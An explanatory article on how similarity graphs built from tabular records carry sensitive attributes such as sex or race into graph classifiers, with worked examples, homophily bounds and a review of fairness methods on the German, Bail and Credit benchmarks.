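# How similarity graphs pass sensitive attributes to classifiers, and how splitting the features tests for it

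## What is a similarity graph, and how does a classifier learn from it?

A similarity graph is a network in which each node is a record, usually one per person, and an edge links two nodes when their records are similar. The edges are calculated from the records rather than observed, so two linked people may never have met. Analysts build these graphs from tables of loan applicants, defendants or patients, then use classifiers whose prediction for each person depends partly on the records of that person's neighbours in the graph.

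Similarity graphs raise a question of fairness because they can carry information about sex even after a lender deletes that column from its table. If income and job history differ between men and women, a graph built from those columns will tend to link women to women and men to men. An experimenter can use a feature split to measure how much of this information reaches the predictions, building the edges from one set of columns and giving the classifier another.

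### From a table to a graph

Take five invented loan applicants and two columns, yearly income and years in the current job.

| Applicant | Income (thousand euros) | Years in job | Scaled income | Scaled years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Beth | 35 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Carl | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Dora | 45 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Ed | 55 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last two columns contain the scaled values. Income runs to tens of thousands of euros and job tenure to a dozen years, so without scaling, the distance between two applicants would depend almost entirely on income. The usual remedy is to shift and stretch each numerical column so that it has mean 0 and variance 1, as de Oliveira and Berton do in *A Comparative Analysis of Graph Construction Methods for Fairness...*. One-hot coding replaces a column of categories, such as housing, with a column of zeros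 and ones for each category.

Ana and Beth differ by 1 in scaled income and by 0.5 in scaled years, so the Euclidean distance between them is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12. The distance between Ana and Ed is 3.75.

The last step is to turn the distances into edges. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) graph links each person to the k closest others. With k = 2, Ana is linked to Beth and Dora, and Ed to Carl and Dora. Dora's own two nearest are Carl and Beth, however, so she is on Ed's list but he is not on hers. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, describes two ways to handle this. The usual kNN graph connects two people if either lists the other, while a mutual kNN graph connects them only if both do. The five applicants get six edges under the first rule and four under the second. Under the first, Dora has four neighbours and everybody else has two. She is a small example of a hub,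 a node with far more edges than most. De Oliveira and Berton note that kNN graphs tend to produce hubs.

The threshold graph (or ε-neighbourhood graph) links every pair closer than a fixed distance ε, regardless of rankings. With ε = 1.5, it has only three edges: Ana–Beth, Beth–Dora and Dora–Carl. Ed has no neighbours. A kNN graph gives everyone at least k neighbours, even people with unusual records, whereas a threshold graph gives many neighbours to people with common records and few or none to the rest.

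Thresholds are also harder to set than k, the number of neighbours. *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts* (2026) reports that linking each of 7,532 texts to five neighbours was enough to produce a connected graph, with less than 3% of the edges of the corresponding threshold graph. For tables of people, a common rule of thumb sets k to the square root of the number of records, or about 28 for 800 applicants.

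Researchers differ on whether to weight edges. Von Luxburg notes that people usually leave threshold edges unweighted because they are all short. *Incorporating Fairness in Neighborhood Graphs for Fair Spectral Clustering* (2025) does weight them, using a bell-shaped function that falls off with distance. In *GFLC*, Sulaiman and Roy (2025) build a kNN graph and weight each edge by one over the distance.

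### Computed edges and observed ones

Graph classifiers became known for their results on graphs with observed edges, rather than edges computed from feature similarity. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested theirs mainly on citation networks, where the nodes are documents and the edges are citations. The documents' word counts don't record these citations, and Kipf and Welling expected their method to be especially powerful where the edges hold information missing from the features. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network scored 0.80 with edges and 0.56 without them. Fairness researchers have also used observed graphs, such as friendships on the Slovak social network Pokec and Twitter connections between basketball players.

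A similarity graph's edges contain only information that was already in the table. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* that edges give a classifier nothing new if they only repeat the similarity of the features.

People build similarity graphs mostly because labels are scarce. A lender learns whether a loan was sound only after years of repayments, and a diagnosis takes a doctor's time. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues motivate their method in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* by noting that labels need expensive human work, while unlabelled records are easy to get. If similar people tend to have similar outcomes, the unlabelled records help by showing where the clusters of similar people lie, and a few labels can then serve for a whole cluster. De Oliveira and Berton simulate scarce labels by keeping the labels of only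 10% of their training records. A weaker reason for building a graph is the hope that a method that did so well on citation data will also add some accuracy on tabular data.

Many of the examples come from credit and criminal justice because their data come as tables. *Graph Learning*, a survey by Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), also mentions a medical use, predicting disease from a graph that links patients with similar symptoms.

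### One layer of a graph convolutional network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a classifier that combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling does so in layers, each of which computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Row *i* of $H^{(l)}$ holds the numbers that describe person *i* at the input to layer *l*. For the first layer, these are that person's values in the table's scaled columns. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each row with a weighted sum of that person's own row and the neighbours' rows. Multiplying by $W^{(l)}$ mixes the columns, and training adjusts the entries of $W^{(l)}$. σ is a non-linear function, often one that sets negative numbers to zero.

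The matrix $\hat{A}$ represents the graph. It is built from a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which people share an edge. Adding a link from each person to themselves gives $\tilde{A}$. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of links each person has, including the self-link. The formula divides each entry of $\tilde{A}$ by the square root of the product of the two people's counts, which keeps people with many links from having too much influence on everyone else.

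In the kNN graph above, Ed and Carl each have three links by this count, and Dora has five. Ed's scaled income therefore changes from 1.5 to 1.5/3 + 0/3 + 0.5/√15 = 0.63. The same sum changes Ana's from −1.5 to −0.54. The gap between them shrinks from 3 to less than 1.2 before any training. A second layer repeats the operation on the results, so information travels two steps, which in this small graph is far enough to reach everyone through Dora.

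Kipf and Welling use two layers and convert the final numbers into class probabilities. Training compares predictions with true labels only for labelled people, but unlabelled people's features still enter through $\hat{A}$. Without $\hat{A}$, the formula describes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses each person's features and no edges. The MLP is therefore the natural baseline for measuring what a graph adds. GraphSAGE, another common GNN, applies separate weights to a person's own features and to the summary of their neighbours' features, so it can keep the two separate, whereas a GCN blends them.

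### Label spreading

An older method passes labels along the edges instead of features. The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, label spreading, repeats one update until the scores settle:

$$F(t+1) = \alpha M F(t) + (1-\alpha)Y.$$

*Y* has a row for each person and a column for each class. A labelled person's row has a 1 in the column for their class, and an unlabelled person's row is all zeros. *F* holds the current scores. *M* is the normalised similarity matrix, computed like $\hat{A}$ but from the edge weights and without the self-links. (Zhou and colleagues call it *S*, which fairness research uses for the sensitive attribute.) In each round, a person's new scores combine the neighbours' scores, with weight α, and the person's own initial label, with weight 1 − α. The scores converge to $(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha M)^{-1}Y$, where *I* is the identity matrix, and each person is then assigned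 the class with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.99 in their experiments, so nearly all the weight was on the neighbours.

Suppose the lender knows only that Ana defaulted and Ed repaid. The kNN graph consists of two triangles that meet at Dora. On this graph, the classifier predicts that Beth will default, like Ana, and that Carl will repay, like Ed. The two labels tie exactly for Dora. In the threshold graph, Ed has no edges, so his label can't spread, while Ana's spreads through Beth and Dora to Carl. The classifier now predicts that Carl will default. Only the rule for drawing edges has changed, since Carl's record and everyone's labels are the same as before.

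### The sensitive attribute and three measurements

A sensitive attribute (S) is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which decisions should not depend. Most of the studies discussed here treat it as having two values, 0 and 1. *Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and colleagues, 2026) defines three standard measurements, two of the predictions and one of the graph, in the form that most of the field uses.

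The statistical parity gap (ΔSP) is the difference between the groups in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{SP} = \left|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1)\right|.$$

If a model approves 70 of 100 men and 25 of 50 women, the approval rates are 70% and 50%, so ΔSP is 20 percentage points regardless of the true outcomes.

They do in the equal opportunity gap (ΔEO), which makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is positive:

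$$\Delta_{EO} = \left|t_0 - t_1\right|, \qquad t_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\ y=1).$$

Here $t_g$ is the rate of positive predictions among the truly positive members of group *g*.

Suppose 80 of those men and 30 of those women would repay, and the model approves 64 of the 80 men and 21 of the 30 women. The approval rates among people who would repay are 80% for men and 70% for women, so ΔEO is 10 points.

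Sensitive homophily (*h*) is the share of edges that join two people with the same sensitive attribute. Ana, Beth and Dora are women, Carl and Ed are men, and four of the six edges in their kNN graph join people of the same sex, so *h* = 4/6, or 0.67. Whether that is high depends on the group sizes. These five people form ten possible pairs, four of them same-sex, so edges drawn at random would give an *h* of 0.4 on average. In a large table, the chance level is close to the sum of the squared group shares. If there are two groups and one makes up 90% of the table, the chance level is about 0.82.

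### The German, Bail and Credit graphs

Much of the published evidence comes from three graphs that Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) introduced in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*. Qian and colleagues call them semi-synthetic, meaning that the people and their records are real but the edges are computed.

| | German | Bail (also "Recidivism") | Credit |
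|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,000 clients of a German bank | 18,876 US defendants released on bail, 1990–2009 | 30,000 credit card customers |
| An edge means | similar credit accounts | similar criminal record and demographics | similar spending and payment patterns |
| Similarity needed, as share of the maximum | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Edges | 22,242 | 321,308 | 1,436,858 |
| Label | good or bad credit risk | bail or no bail | default or no default |
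| Sensitive attribute | sex | race (Black/White) | age (25 and under/over 25) |

All three are threshold graphs. Agarwal and colleagues convert distance *d* into similarity as 1/(1 + *d*) and link two people whose similarity reaches the stated share of the maximum. If the maximum is 1, as it is when two records are identical, the German cut-off is a distance of 0.25. They do not specify whether they take the maximum over the whole table or separately for each person. In threshold graphs, the number of neighbours typically varies widely from person to person. In Bail, the average is 34 and the standard deviation is 47.

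Everyone in the Bail table was released, so the label "no bail" does not record a judge's refusal. Agarwal and colleagues explain it as "likely to commit a violent crime" if released, though in their appendix they refer to violent or nonviolent crime. *FairMILE* (2022), a later paper that uses the same graph, describes the task as predicting violent crime.

ΔSP and ΔEO can disagree when the groups have different rates of good risks, as in the German dataset. By Qian and colleagues' counts, 499 of the 690 men (72.3%) and 201 of the 310 women (64.8%) are good risks, so a classifier with no errors would have a ΔEO of zero and a ΔSP of 7.5 points. Qian and colleagues also found that, on these three graphs, an MLP without edges predicted about as well as or better than a GCN, with a smaller ΔSP.

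The graphs differ a good deal in how often their edges join people in the same sensitive group. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues report *h* = 0.80 for German, 0.53 for Bail and 0.89 for Credit. Given the group sizes, the chance levels are about 0.57, 0.50 and 0.84. German is therefore the clearly segregated graph, while Bail is barely above chance even though demographic columns helped to determine its edges. Credit has the highest *h*, but mostly because about 91% of its customers are in one age group. Its excess over chance is uncertain. Qian and colleagues list same-group edge shares that closely match the *h* values for German and Bail but add up to 0.96 for Credit, which would more than double that excess.

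## How does a sensitive attribute enter a graph from which it was left out?

Even if a lender deletes the sex column before computing distances, information about sex can still enter the graph through proxies. A proxy is any column, or combination of columns, that partly predicts the sensitive attribute. The graph becomes more segregated by that attribute as the prediction improves. A theorem from the 1960s quantifies this relationship for nearest-neighbour graphs.

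### Why deleting the column fails

The best-known proxy is an address. In redlining, a business refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods, which turns away most people of a certain race without asking anyone's race. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) discuss redlining alongside less obvious cases in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. In one, the Duke Power Company selected workers by high school diplomas and intelligence test scores, both of which correlated with race. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971, giving rise to the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a selection process that looks neutral can be unlawful because its outcomes differ widely between groups.

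Deleting a sensitive column works when nothing else in the table correlates with it. Song and Palanisamy (2024) tested this in *MAPPING* on synthetic data, using distance correlation, a measure that ranges from 0% to 100% and is 0% only when two sets of variables are independent. In one table, deleting two sensitive columns cut the distance correlation between the table and those attributes from 29.50% to 4.46%. In another, where the remaining columns also differed between the groups, it fell only from 72.76% to 72.68%. The group averages in the second table are at least 20 standard deviations apart on some columns, which makes those columns much stronger proxies than real ones.

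Weak proxies add up, though. Suppose two groups of equal size differ slightly on one feature, which has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. It averages 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. The best way to guess someone's group is to check whether their value is above or below zero, and this is right 69% of the time. Now suppose there are *d* independent features like this one. The best guess uses their sum, which averages *d*/2 in one group and −*d*/2 in the other, with a standard deviation of only √*d*. The averages move away from zero faster than the spread grows, so the accuracy rises:

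$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{d}/2\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Four features give 84% and nine give 93%.

An auditor who inspected the nine columns one at a time would find that each is a mediocre proxy for the sensitive attribute. Song and Palanisamy's debiasing method begins with this kind of inspection, deleting any column whose distance correlation with the sensitive attribute reaches a cut-off such as 70%. None of the nine would reach it, though Song and Palanisamy describe the step as a coarse screening and follow it with others. Independence also matters here, because nine copies of the same column would still give only 69%. The columns of a real table fall somewhere between copies and independent features.

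Deleting the columns related to the sensitive attribute as well doesn't reliably help. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, tested this on a GCN that already lacked the sensitive attribute. The statistical parity gap rose from 5.69 to 6.08 points on the Bail graph and from 11.63 to 12.88 on Credit, though the Credit results varied enough between runs that the rise could be noise. On a graph of basketball players, the gap fell from 28.34 to 24.82. They describe removing columns but not redrawing edges, so the edges of Bail and Credit may still have carried the information in the deleted columns.

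### Testing for proxies by predicting the attribute

As a test, Feldman and colleagues propose trying to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other columns together. If even the best predictor does badly, no classifier that uses those columns can treat the groups very differently.

Plain accuracy is a poor yardstick for this. In a table where 90% of people belong to one group, a constant guess is 90% accurate. Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate (BER) instead, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

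$$\text{BER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\hat{s}=0 \mid s=1) + P(\hat{s}=1 \mid s=0)\right].$$

A constant guess has a BER of 1/2 whatever the group sizes, and so does a coin flip.

To decide how low a BER is worrying, they connect it to the 80% rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. Under this rule, a selection process has disparate impact if it selects the disadvantaged group at no more than 80% of the other group's rate. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women, so that the women's rate is exactly 80% of the men's. Someone who saw only the decisions could guess that everyone approved is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. These guesses would be wrong for 50% of the men and 40% of the women, which gives a BER of 0.45.

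The same trick works for any decision that breaks the rule. If the approval rate in the disadvantaged group is β, the rate in the other group must be at least β/0.8, or 1.25β. The BER of the outsider's guess is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \beta - 1.25\beta\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\beta}{8}.$$

The lender's classifier computed those decisions from the columns, so the columns must predict sex at least this well. Therefore, if the best possible predictor of sex from those columns has a BER above 1/2 − β/8, no classifier that uses them and approves a share β of women can break the 80% rule.

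Feldman and colleagues tested the certificate on three tables: the German credit data, where the sensitive attribute was age; a census table of 48,842 people, where it was sex; and the promotion exams of 118 firefighters, where it was race. They made 20 altered versions of each, shifting the columns step by step until the groups looked alike. All three original tables led to decisions that broke the 80% rule. Among the versions that passed the test, only a few broke the rule, and these were very close to the threshold.

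The certificate is weakest where approvals are rare. A lender that approves 2% of men and 1% of women is far outside the 80% rule, yet its decisions predict sex with a BER of 0.495, barely better than a coin flip. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows more generally that a classifier can have disparate impact of any severity while its BER stays arbitrarily close to 1/2. The certificate also assumes the best possible predictor, so an auditor who tries one simple model and fails has shown very little. A low BER proves only that some classifier could discriminate using these columns, and the one the lender trains might not.

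### From predictable features to segregated edges

One simple way to predict the deleted attribute is to copy its value from the person with the most similar record. This is the nearest-neighbour classifier, and each of its mistakes corresponds to an edge in the graph between two people with different values of the attribute.

Among the five loan applicants, Ana and Beth are each other's nearest neighbours and Ed's is Carl, so copying the nearest neighbour's sex gives the right answer for all three. It gives the wrong answer for Carl and Dora, who are nearest to each other. Copying fails exactly when the link from a person to their nearest neighbour joins a man and a woman, so the error rate and the share of cross-sex links are both two in five. With *k* neighbours, the share of links that cross between groups is the average error rate from copying the first neighbour, the second, and so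 on up to the *k*th.

We can predict this error rate in a large table. Let η be the share of women among people with a given record. The nearest neighbours of someone with that record have almost the same record, so their sexes are like independent draws from the same mix. The two ends of an edge therefore differ in sex with probability 2η(1 − η). Someone who knew η and always guessed the more common sex would be wrong with probability *r*, the smaller of η and 1 − η, so the probability that the two ends differ is also 2*r*(1 − *r*).

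Since *r* is never more than 1/2, 2*r*(1 − *r*) is never less than *r*. Averaged over everybody, *r* becomes *R*, the lowest error rate that any predictor of sex could achieve from these columns, and the share of cross-group edges is therefore at least *R*. There is also an upper limit. The curve 2*r*(1 − *r*) bends downwards, so its average can't exceed its value at the average *r*. In terms of sensitive homophily *h*,

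$$R \;\le\; 1 - h \;\le\; 2R(1-R).$$

Cover and Hart proved this inequality for the nearest-neighbour classifier in 1967, under some continuity conditions on the data. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gives two short proofs that it holds in the limit for every distribution. One of the proofs is essentially due to Charles Stone.

For the two groups that differ by a little on each feature, the numbers are:

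| Number of features | Best accuracy at predicting the group | Bounds on cross-group edges | Actual limit | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31–43% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 84% | 16–27% | 22% | 0.78 |
| 9 | 93% | 7–12% | 10% | 0.90 |

The bounds need only *R*. The "actual limit" uses the bell shape of the features, for which the average of 2η(1 − η) works out at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-d/8}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\cosh(\sqrt{d}\,Z/2)}\right],$$

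with *Z* a standard normal variable. So nine columns, each of them a poor guide to group membership, produce a graph in which nine edges out of ten stay within a group. Chance alone would give five out of ten.

Statisticians have long used the same count to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They pool the samples, draw a graph and count the edges between the samples. Few such edges mean that the samples differ. According to *Asymptotic Distribution and Detection Thresholds for Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs* (2015), Friedman and Rafsky suggested the *k*-nearest-neighbour version, and Schilling and Henze later studied it. Kanekar (2025) shows in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* that the count has the same kind of limit when *k* grows with the table as when it stays fixed, and that a larger *k* helps the test detect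 smaller differences. The results on detection require *k* to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of records. For 30,000 records that root is about 13, while the square-root rule of thumb would set *k* to 173.

### When the bounds hold

The lower bound holds however small the table is, because copying a neighbour's attribute is a way of predicting it, and no predictor does better than *R* on average. The upper bound requires neighbours whose records are nearly identical, which takes a lot of data when there are many columns.

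It is hard to say exactly how much. Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds*, studied the question for a related graph, the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the records with the smallest total edge length. Even for smooth data, their upper bound on the gap between the expected share of cross-group edges and its limit shrinks only like $N^{-1/(2d)}$, where *N* is the number of records and *d* the number of columns. With 13 columns, as many as Credit has, a table ten times larger lowers this bound by about 8%. The bound describes the worst case, so the gap in a real graph may be smaller. But in simulations with two, four and eight dimensions, they also found slower convergence in higher dimensions.

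The derivation also assumes that people enter the table independently. A table of married couples with joint incomes breaks this assumption, because the record most like a woman's may well be her husband's. The graph built from such a table could have far more cross-sex edges than the upper bound allows, even if income predicts sex quite well in the population.

*R* refers to the columns that determine the edges, which aren't necessarily the columns given to the classifier. The difference matters most when an analyst draws the edges first and deletes the sensitive column afterwards. Then *R* is zero, and in a large enough nearest-neighbour graph almost every edge would connect two members of the same group.

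German, Bail and Credit are threshold graphs, for which the bounds can fail. In these graphs, people in crowded regions have the most neighbours, so the share of cross-group edges depends mostly on those regions. In the one-feature example, the crowded region is the middle, where the groups overlap. A threshold graph with a very small cut-off distance would have 44% cross-group edges, slightly more than the upper bound of 43%. Better proxies still mean fewer cross-group edges, but one can't infer *R* from a threshold graph in the same way.

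### Comparing homophily with chance

In the four-feature example, an *h* of 0.78 reflects a strong dependence on group membership, even though a table with a 90:10 split would have a higher *h*, 0.82, by chance alone.

The chance level follows from counting pairs. *A label-efficient two-sample test* (2021) gives the expected number of cross-group edges in a spanning tree when the groups do not differ: $2n_0n_1/n$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes and *n* is their sum. The tree has *n* − 1 edges. In a large table the cross-group share is therefore close to 2*pq*, where *p* and *q* are the groups' shares of the table, so the chance level of *h* is

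$$c = 1 - 2pq = p^2 + q^2.$$

With more than two groups, *c* is still the sum of the squared shares.

Omitting this correction can reverse a finding. In one of Song and Palanisamy's synthetic graphs, built to have biased edges, *h* is 0.67 for the less important of two sensitive attributes, which they read as relatively high. But the groups number 500 and 2,000, so the chance level is 0.68, and by this measure the edges are not segregated by that attribute. They are segregated by the other attribute, for which *h* is 0.80 against a chance level of 0.60.

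A natural correction is to divide the excess over chance by the largest excess possible, (*h* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). This turns out to be more than a convenient rescaling. Sekeh and colleagues give the limiting share of cross-group edges as

$$2pq\int \frac{f_0(x)\,f_1(x)}{p f_0(x) + q f_1(x)}\,dx,$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ describe how the records of each group are distributed. This is the average of 2η(1 − η) written out, so it holds for nearest-neighbour graphs as well as for spanning trees. The integral is 1 if the two distributions are the same and 0 if they don't overlap. One minus the integral is the Henze–Penrose divergence, an established measure of the difference between two distributions, and rearranging the formula shows that the corrected homophily converges to exactly this number. In the examples with one, four and nine features, it is 0.20, 0.55 and 0.80.

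For threshold graphs, the corrected figure is only an index, but it is still a better one than *h*. The correction lowers German's *h* from 0.80 to 0.53, Bail's from 0.53 to 0.06, and Credit's, the highest of the three, from 0.89 to about 0.3. Qian and colleagues' edge counts put Credit's *h* at 0.96, which would give a corrected figure of about 0.75 instead.

In a small table, one also needs to know how far *h* can differ from *c* by chance. The simplest check is to keep the edges fixed, shuffle the sensitive attribute among the people, recompute *h*, and repeat this many times. This works for any graph. Hubs do not change the average of the shuffled values, but they widen the spread when the groups differ in size.

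### Predicting the attribute from edges and features

Even corrected homophily can miss information, because it is computed one edge at a time. For example, in a graph with equal numbers of women and men, every woman could have eight neighbours and every man four, while exactly half of the edges join people of the same sex. Then *h* is at its chance level, but the number of neighbours a person has still reveals their sex.

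A majority vote among several neighbours also predicts the group more accurately than copying one neighbour. In the one-feature example, a single neighbour gives the right group 60% of the time, while a vote among many close neighbours approaches 69%, the highest possible accuracy.

A stronger measure is therefore to run Feldman and colleagues' test on all the released data, including the edges. Privacy researchers call this test an attribute inference attack. Song and Palanisamy imagine an organisation that deletes the sensitive columns and then publishes the remaining features, the edges and the labels. The attacker also knows the sensitive attribute of a few people, perhaps because they disclosed it, and trains a GCN on those few to infer it for everyone else.

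Song and Palanisamy varied the share of people whose sensitive attribute was known, from 0.3125% to 20%, or about 8 to 500 people in their 2,500-person synthetic dataset. Even with very few known values, the attack recovered the attribute for the rest, and its accuracy and correlation with the true attribute generally rose as more values became known. When they applied simple fairness corrections to both features and edges, the attack's accuracy fell by about 10%.

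They also found that biased edges helped the attacker less than biased features did. This may not carry over to similarity graphs. When the groups are 20 standard deviations apart, the features alone reveal the attribute, so the edges can add little. And when the features are unrelated to the attribute, a GCN is a poor choice of attacker because it works by averaging those features over neighbours. Label spreading, which would pass the known attribute values along the edges, could exploit a segregated graph much better.

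An auditor who uses this measure should try several predictors and report the balanced error rate. On Credit, guessing "over 25" for everyone is right about 91% of the time, so a raw accuracy of 90% would not by itself show that age can be predicted from the data. Running the attack with and without the edges also helps to show what the edges contribute. Edges computed entirely from released columns add no information in principle, though they may make the existing information easier to use. If some of the columns used to compute the edges were withheld, the edges can reveal part of what those columns contained.

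### When nobody recorded the attribute

All of these measures require the true sensitive attribute for at least some people, and those data often don't exist. *fairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US creditors, who must treat applicants fairly without collecting their race, religion, nationality or sex. People may also withhold the information. For example, a woman applying for a software job might leave her gender off her profile because she expects discrimination. Wang, Gu and colleagues add that European data protection law sets strict requirements for collecting such data.

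Older methods for this situation mostly do not use graphs. Among the methods *fairGNN-WOD* compares, KSMOTE clusters people by their features and treats the clusters as stand-ins for demographic groups. FairRF requires an expert to name columns that relate to the sensitive attribute, then reduces the correlation between those columns and the predictions. An earlier graph method, FairGNN, estimates missing values of the sensitive attribute but needs the true values for some people.

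*fairGNN-WOD* infers the attribute from the edges and features together, with no true values in training. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs the input from them. A second stage treats the inferred attribute as if it were real and trains a GNN whose predictions depend on it as little as possible. If most people with good outcomes are men, the autoencoder may learn to infer "man" from signs of a good outcome, so the training penalises any dependence between the hidden numbers and the outcome label. When the researchers removed this penalty, the final predictions became less fair.

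The penalty also limits how closely the inferred attribute can match the real one, because real sensitive attributes often depend on the label. In the German data, men are good credit risks more often than women, so an inferred attribute that is independent of credit risk can't match sex exactly.

On the Credit dataset, with age as the hidden attribute, *fairGNN-WOD* reduced the statistical parity gap from 11.7 points for an ordinary GCN to 3.6, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. KSMOTE and FairRF, adapted to graphs, reduced the gap to 7.1 and 6.7 points. The paper doesn't report how often the inferred age group was correct, so it's hard to tell whether the method narrows the gap by inferring age or in some other way.

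Wang, Gu and colleagues avoid guessing what the sensitive attribute is. Their method, Fairwos, trains an encoder to compress the features and edges into a small set of numbers and treats each number as a pseudo-sensitive attribute. They reason that if race affects the predictions only through things like postal codes and edges, limiting the influence of each number should also limit the influence of race. For each person, Fairwos looks for real people in the data who have the same label but a different value of the pseudo-sensitive attribute, and trains the network to represent them all similarly.

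Fairwos reduced the parity gap only modestly on similarity graphs. With a GCN, the gap fell from 5.69 to 5.06 points on Bail and from 11.63 to 9.22 on Credit. The standard deviations for Fairwos across ten runs were 1.42 on Bail and 5.44 on Credit. One likely difficulty is that the encoder is trained to predict the label, so the numbers it produces are also the most useful ones for the classifier.

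Both teams could measure these gaps only because their benchmark tables include race and age, which the teams withheld during training and used in the test. A lender that never collected the attribute would have to obtain true values for at least a sample of its applicants to run the same check.

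## How does group information in the edges reach the predictions?

A segregated graph can do harm only when a classifier combines records along its edges. A GNN averages the features of each person's neighbours, and label spreading averages their labels. The columns used to draw the edges determine who those neighbours are, so either average can carry information from columns that the classifier never received.

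### What a neighbour average contains

The graph features, G, are the columns used to draw the edges, and the classifier features, C, are the columns given to the classifier. For the five loan applicants, G is income and years in the current job. Suppose C is a single new column, the amount each applicant wants to borrow: 10,000 euros for Ana, 8,000 for Beth, 14,000 for Carl, 9,000 for Dora and 10,000 for Ed. An MLP that sees only this column must give Ana and Ed the same score. A GNN can give them different scores, because Ana's neighbours in the kNN graph want to borrow 8,500 euros on average and Ed's want to borrow 11,500. Income and job tenure can therefore affect the GNN's scores even though it never receives those columns, because they determined who the neighbours are.

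In a large table, a person with graph features *g* has neighbours with nearly the same graph features, so the average of their values of C estimates

$$m(g) = \mathbb{E}[C \mid G = g].$$

This is a function of the graph features alone. *Node Regression on Latent Position Random Graphs via Local Averaging* (Gjorgjevski, Keriven and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for random graphs in which each node has a hidden position and nearby nodes are more likely to share an edge. Averaging over a node's neighbours tends to the Nadaraya–Watson estimate, a standard method for averaging nearby observations when their positions are known. It also converges at the same rate, provided that the average number of neighbours grows with the graph, however slowly. However, the graph fixes the size of the region being averaged. If the region is too small, the average is noisy, and if it is too large,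 the average mixes people with quite different records.

*Not too little, not too much* (2022) analyses a linear GNN on graphs where the edges depend on all of a node's hidden variables but the node features contain only part of them. This closely resembles the case where a classifier's features leave out some of the graph features.

How much the average adds depends on how C relates to G. If C is independent of G, *m*(*g*) is the same for everybody, so the average is a constant plus noise. If C and G are the same columns, the average is a less precise copy of the person's own record, which the classifier already has. The average adds most when C depends on features in G that C doesn't contain.

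It can then reveal the sensitive attribute even if C alone contains no information about it. Suppose a table has equal numbers of women and men, with 80% of the women in a low pay band and 80% of the men in a high one. The edges link people in the same band, and the classifier's only feature is whether each person has a savings account.

| Share with a savings account | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
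| Low pay | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| High pay | 90% | 60% | 66% |
| Both bands | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Half of the women and half of the men have an account, so knowing whether someone has one doesn't help guess their sex. But the share of neighbours with an account is about 34% for people in the low pay band and about 66% for those in the high one. With 28 neighbours, this share is enough to infer a person's pay band correctly about 96% of the time. Guessing "woman" when the inferred band is low and "man" when it is high is right about 78% of the time.

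The pay band itself would give 80%, and no average over neighbours can do better than that. A person's sex affects who their neighbours are only through their graph features, so the neighbours' records can't reveal more about it than the graph features do. (As before, this assumes that people enter the table independently.)

The classifier learns to use this information if the neighbour average helps to predict repayment, which is the label. The average may help because pay affects repayment, because past repayment differed between women and men, or both. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

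### When averaging sharpens a difference between groups

Often C already differs somewhat between the groups, and averaging can make that difference either clearer or fainter. A simplified calculation shows which.

Suppose the groups are equally large and one column of C averages +μ in one group and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ in each. Everyone has *k* neighbours, and a share *h* of them belong to the person's own group. Within a group, the neighbours' values are independent draws. The expected neighbour average for a member of the first group is

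$$h\mu + (1-h)(-\mu) = (2h-1)\mu,$$

and for a member of the second group it is −(2*h* − 1)μ. The gap between the groups therefore shrinks by the factor 2*h* − 1. But averaging *k* independent values also shrinks the noise, from σ to σ/√*k*. The ratio of gap to noise is multiplied by

$$(2h-1)\sqrt{k},$$

so the groups become easier to tell apart only if this exceeds 1. For *k* = 10, *h* must exceed 0.66.

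A GCN includes the person's own value in the average. With *k* neighbours and one self-link, the multiplier becomes

$$\frac{1+k(2h-1)}{k+1}\,\sqrt{k+1},$$

and for *k* = 10 the threshold falls to 0.62. The last column of the table shows how often the neighbour average would give the right group if the person's own value gave it 69% of the time.

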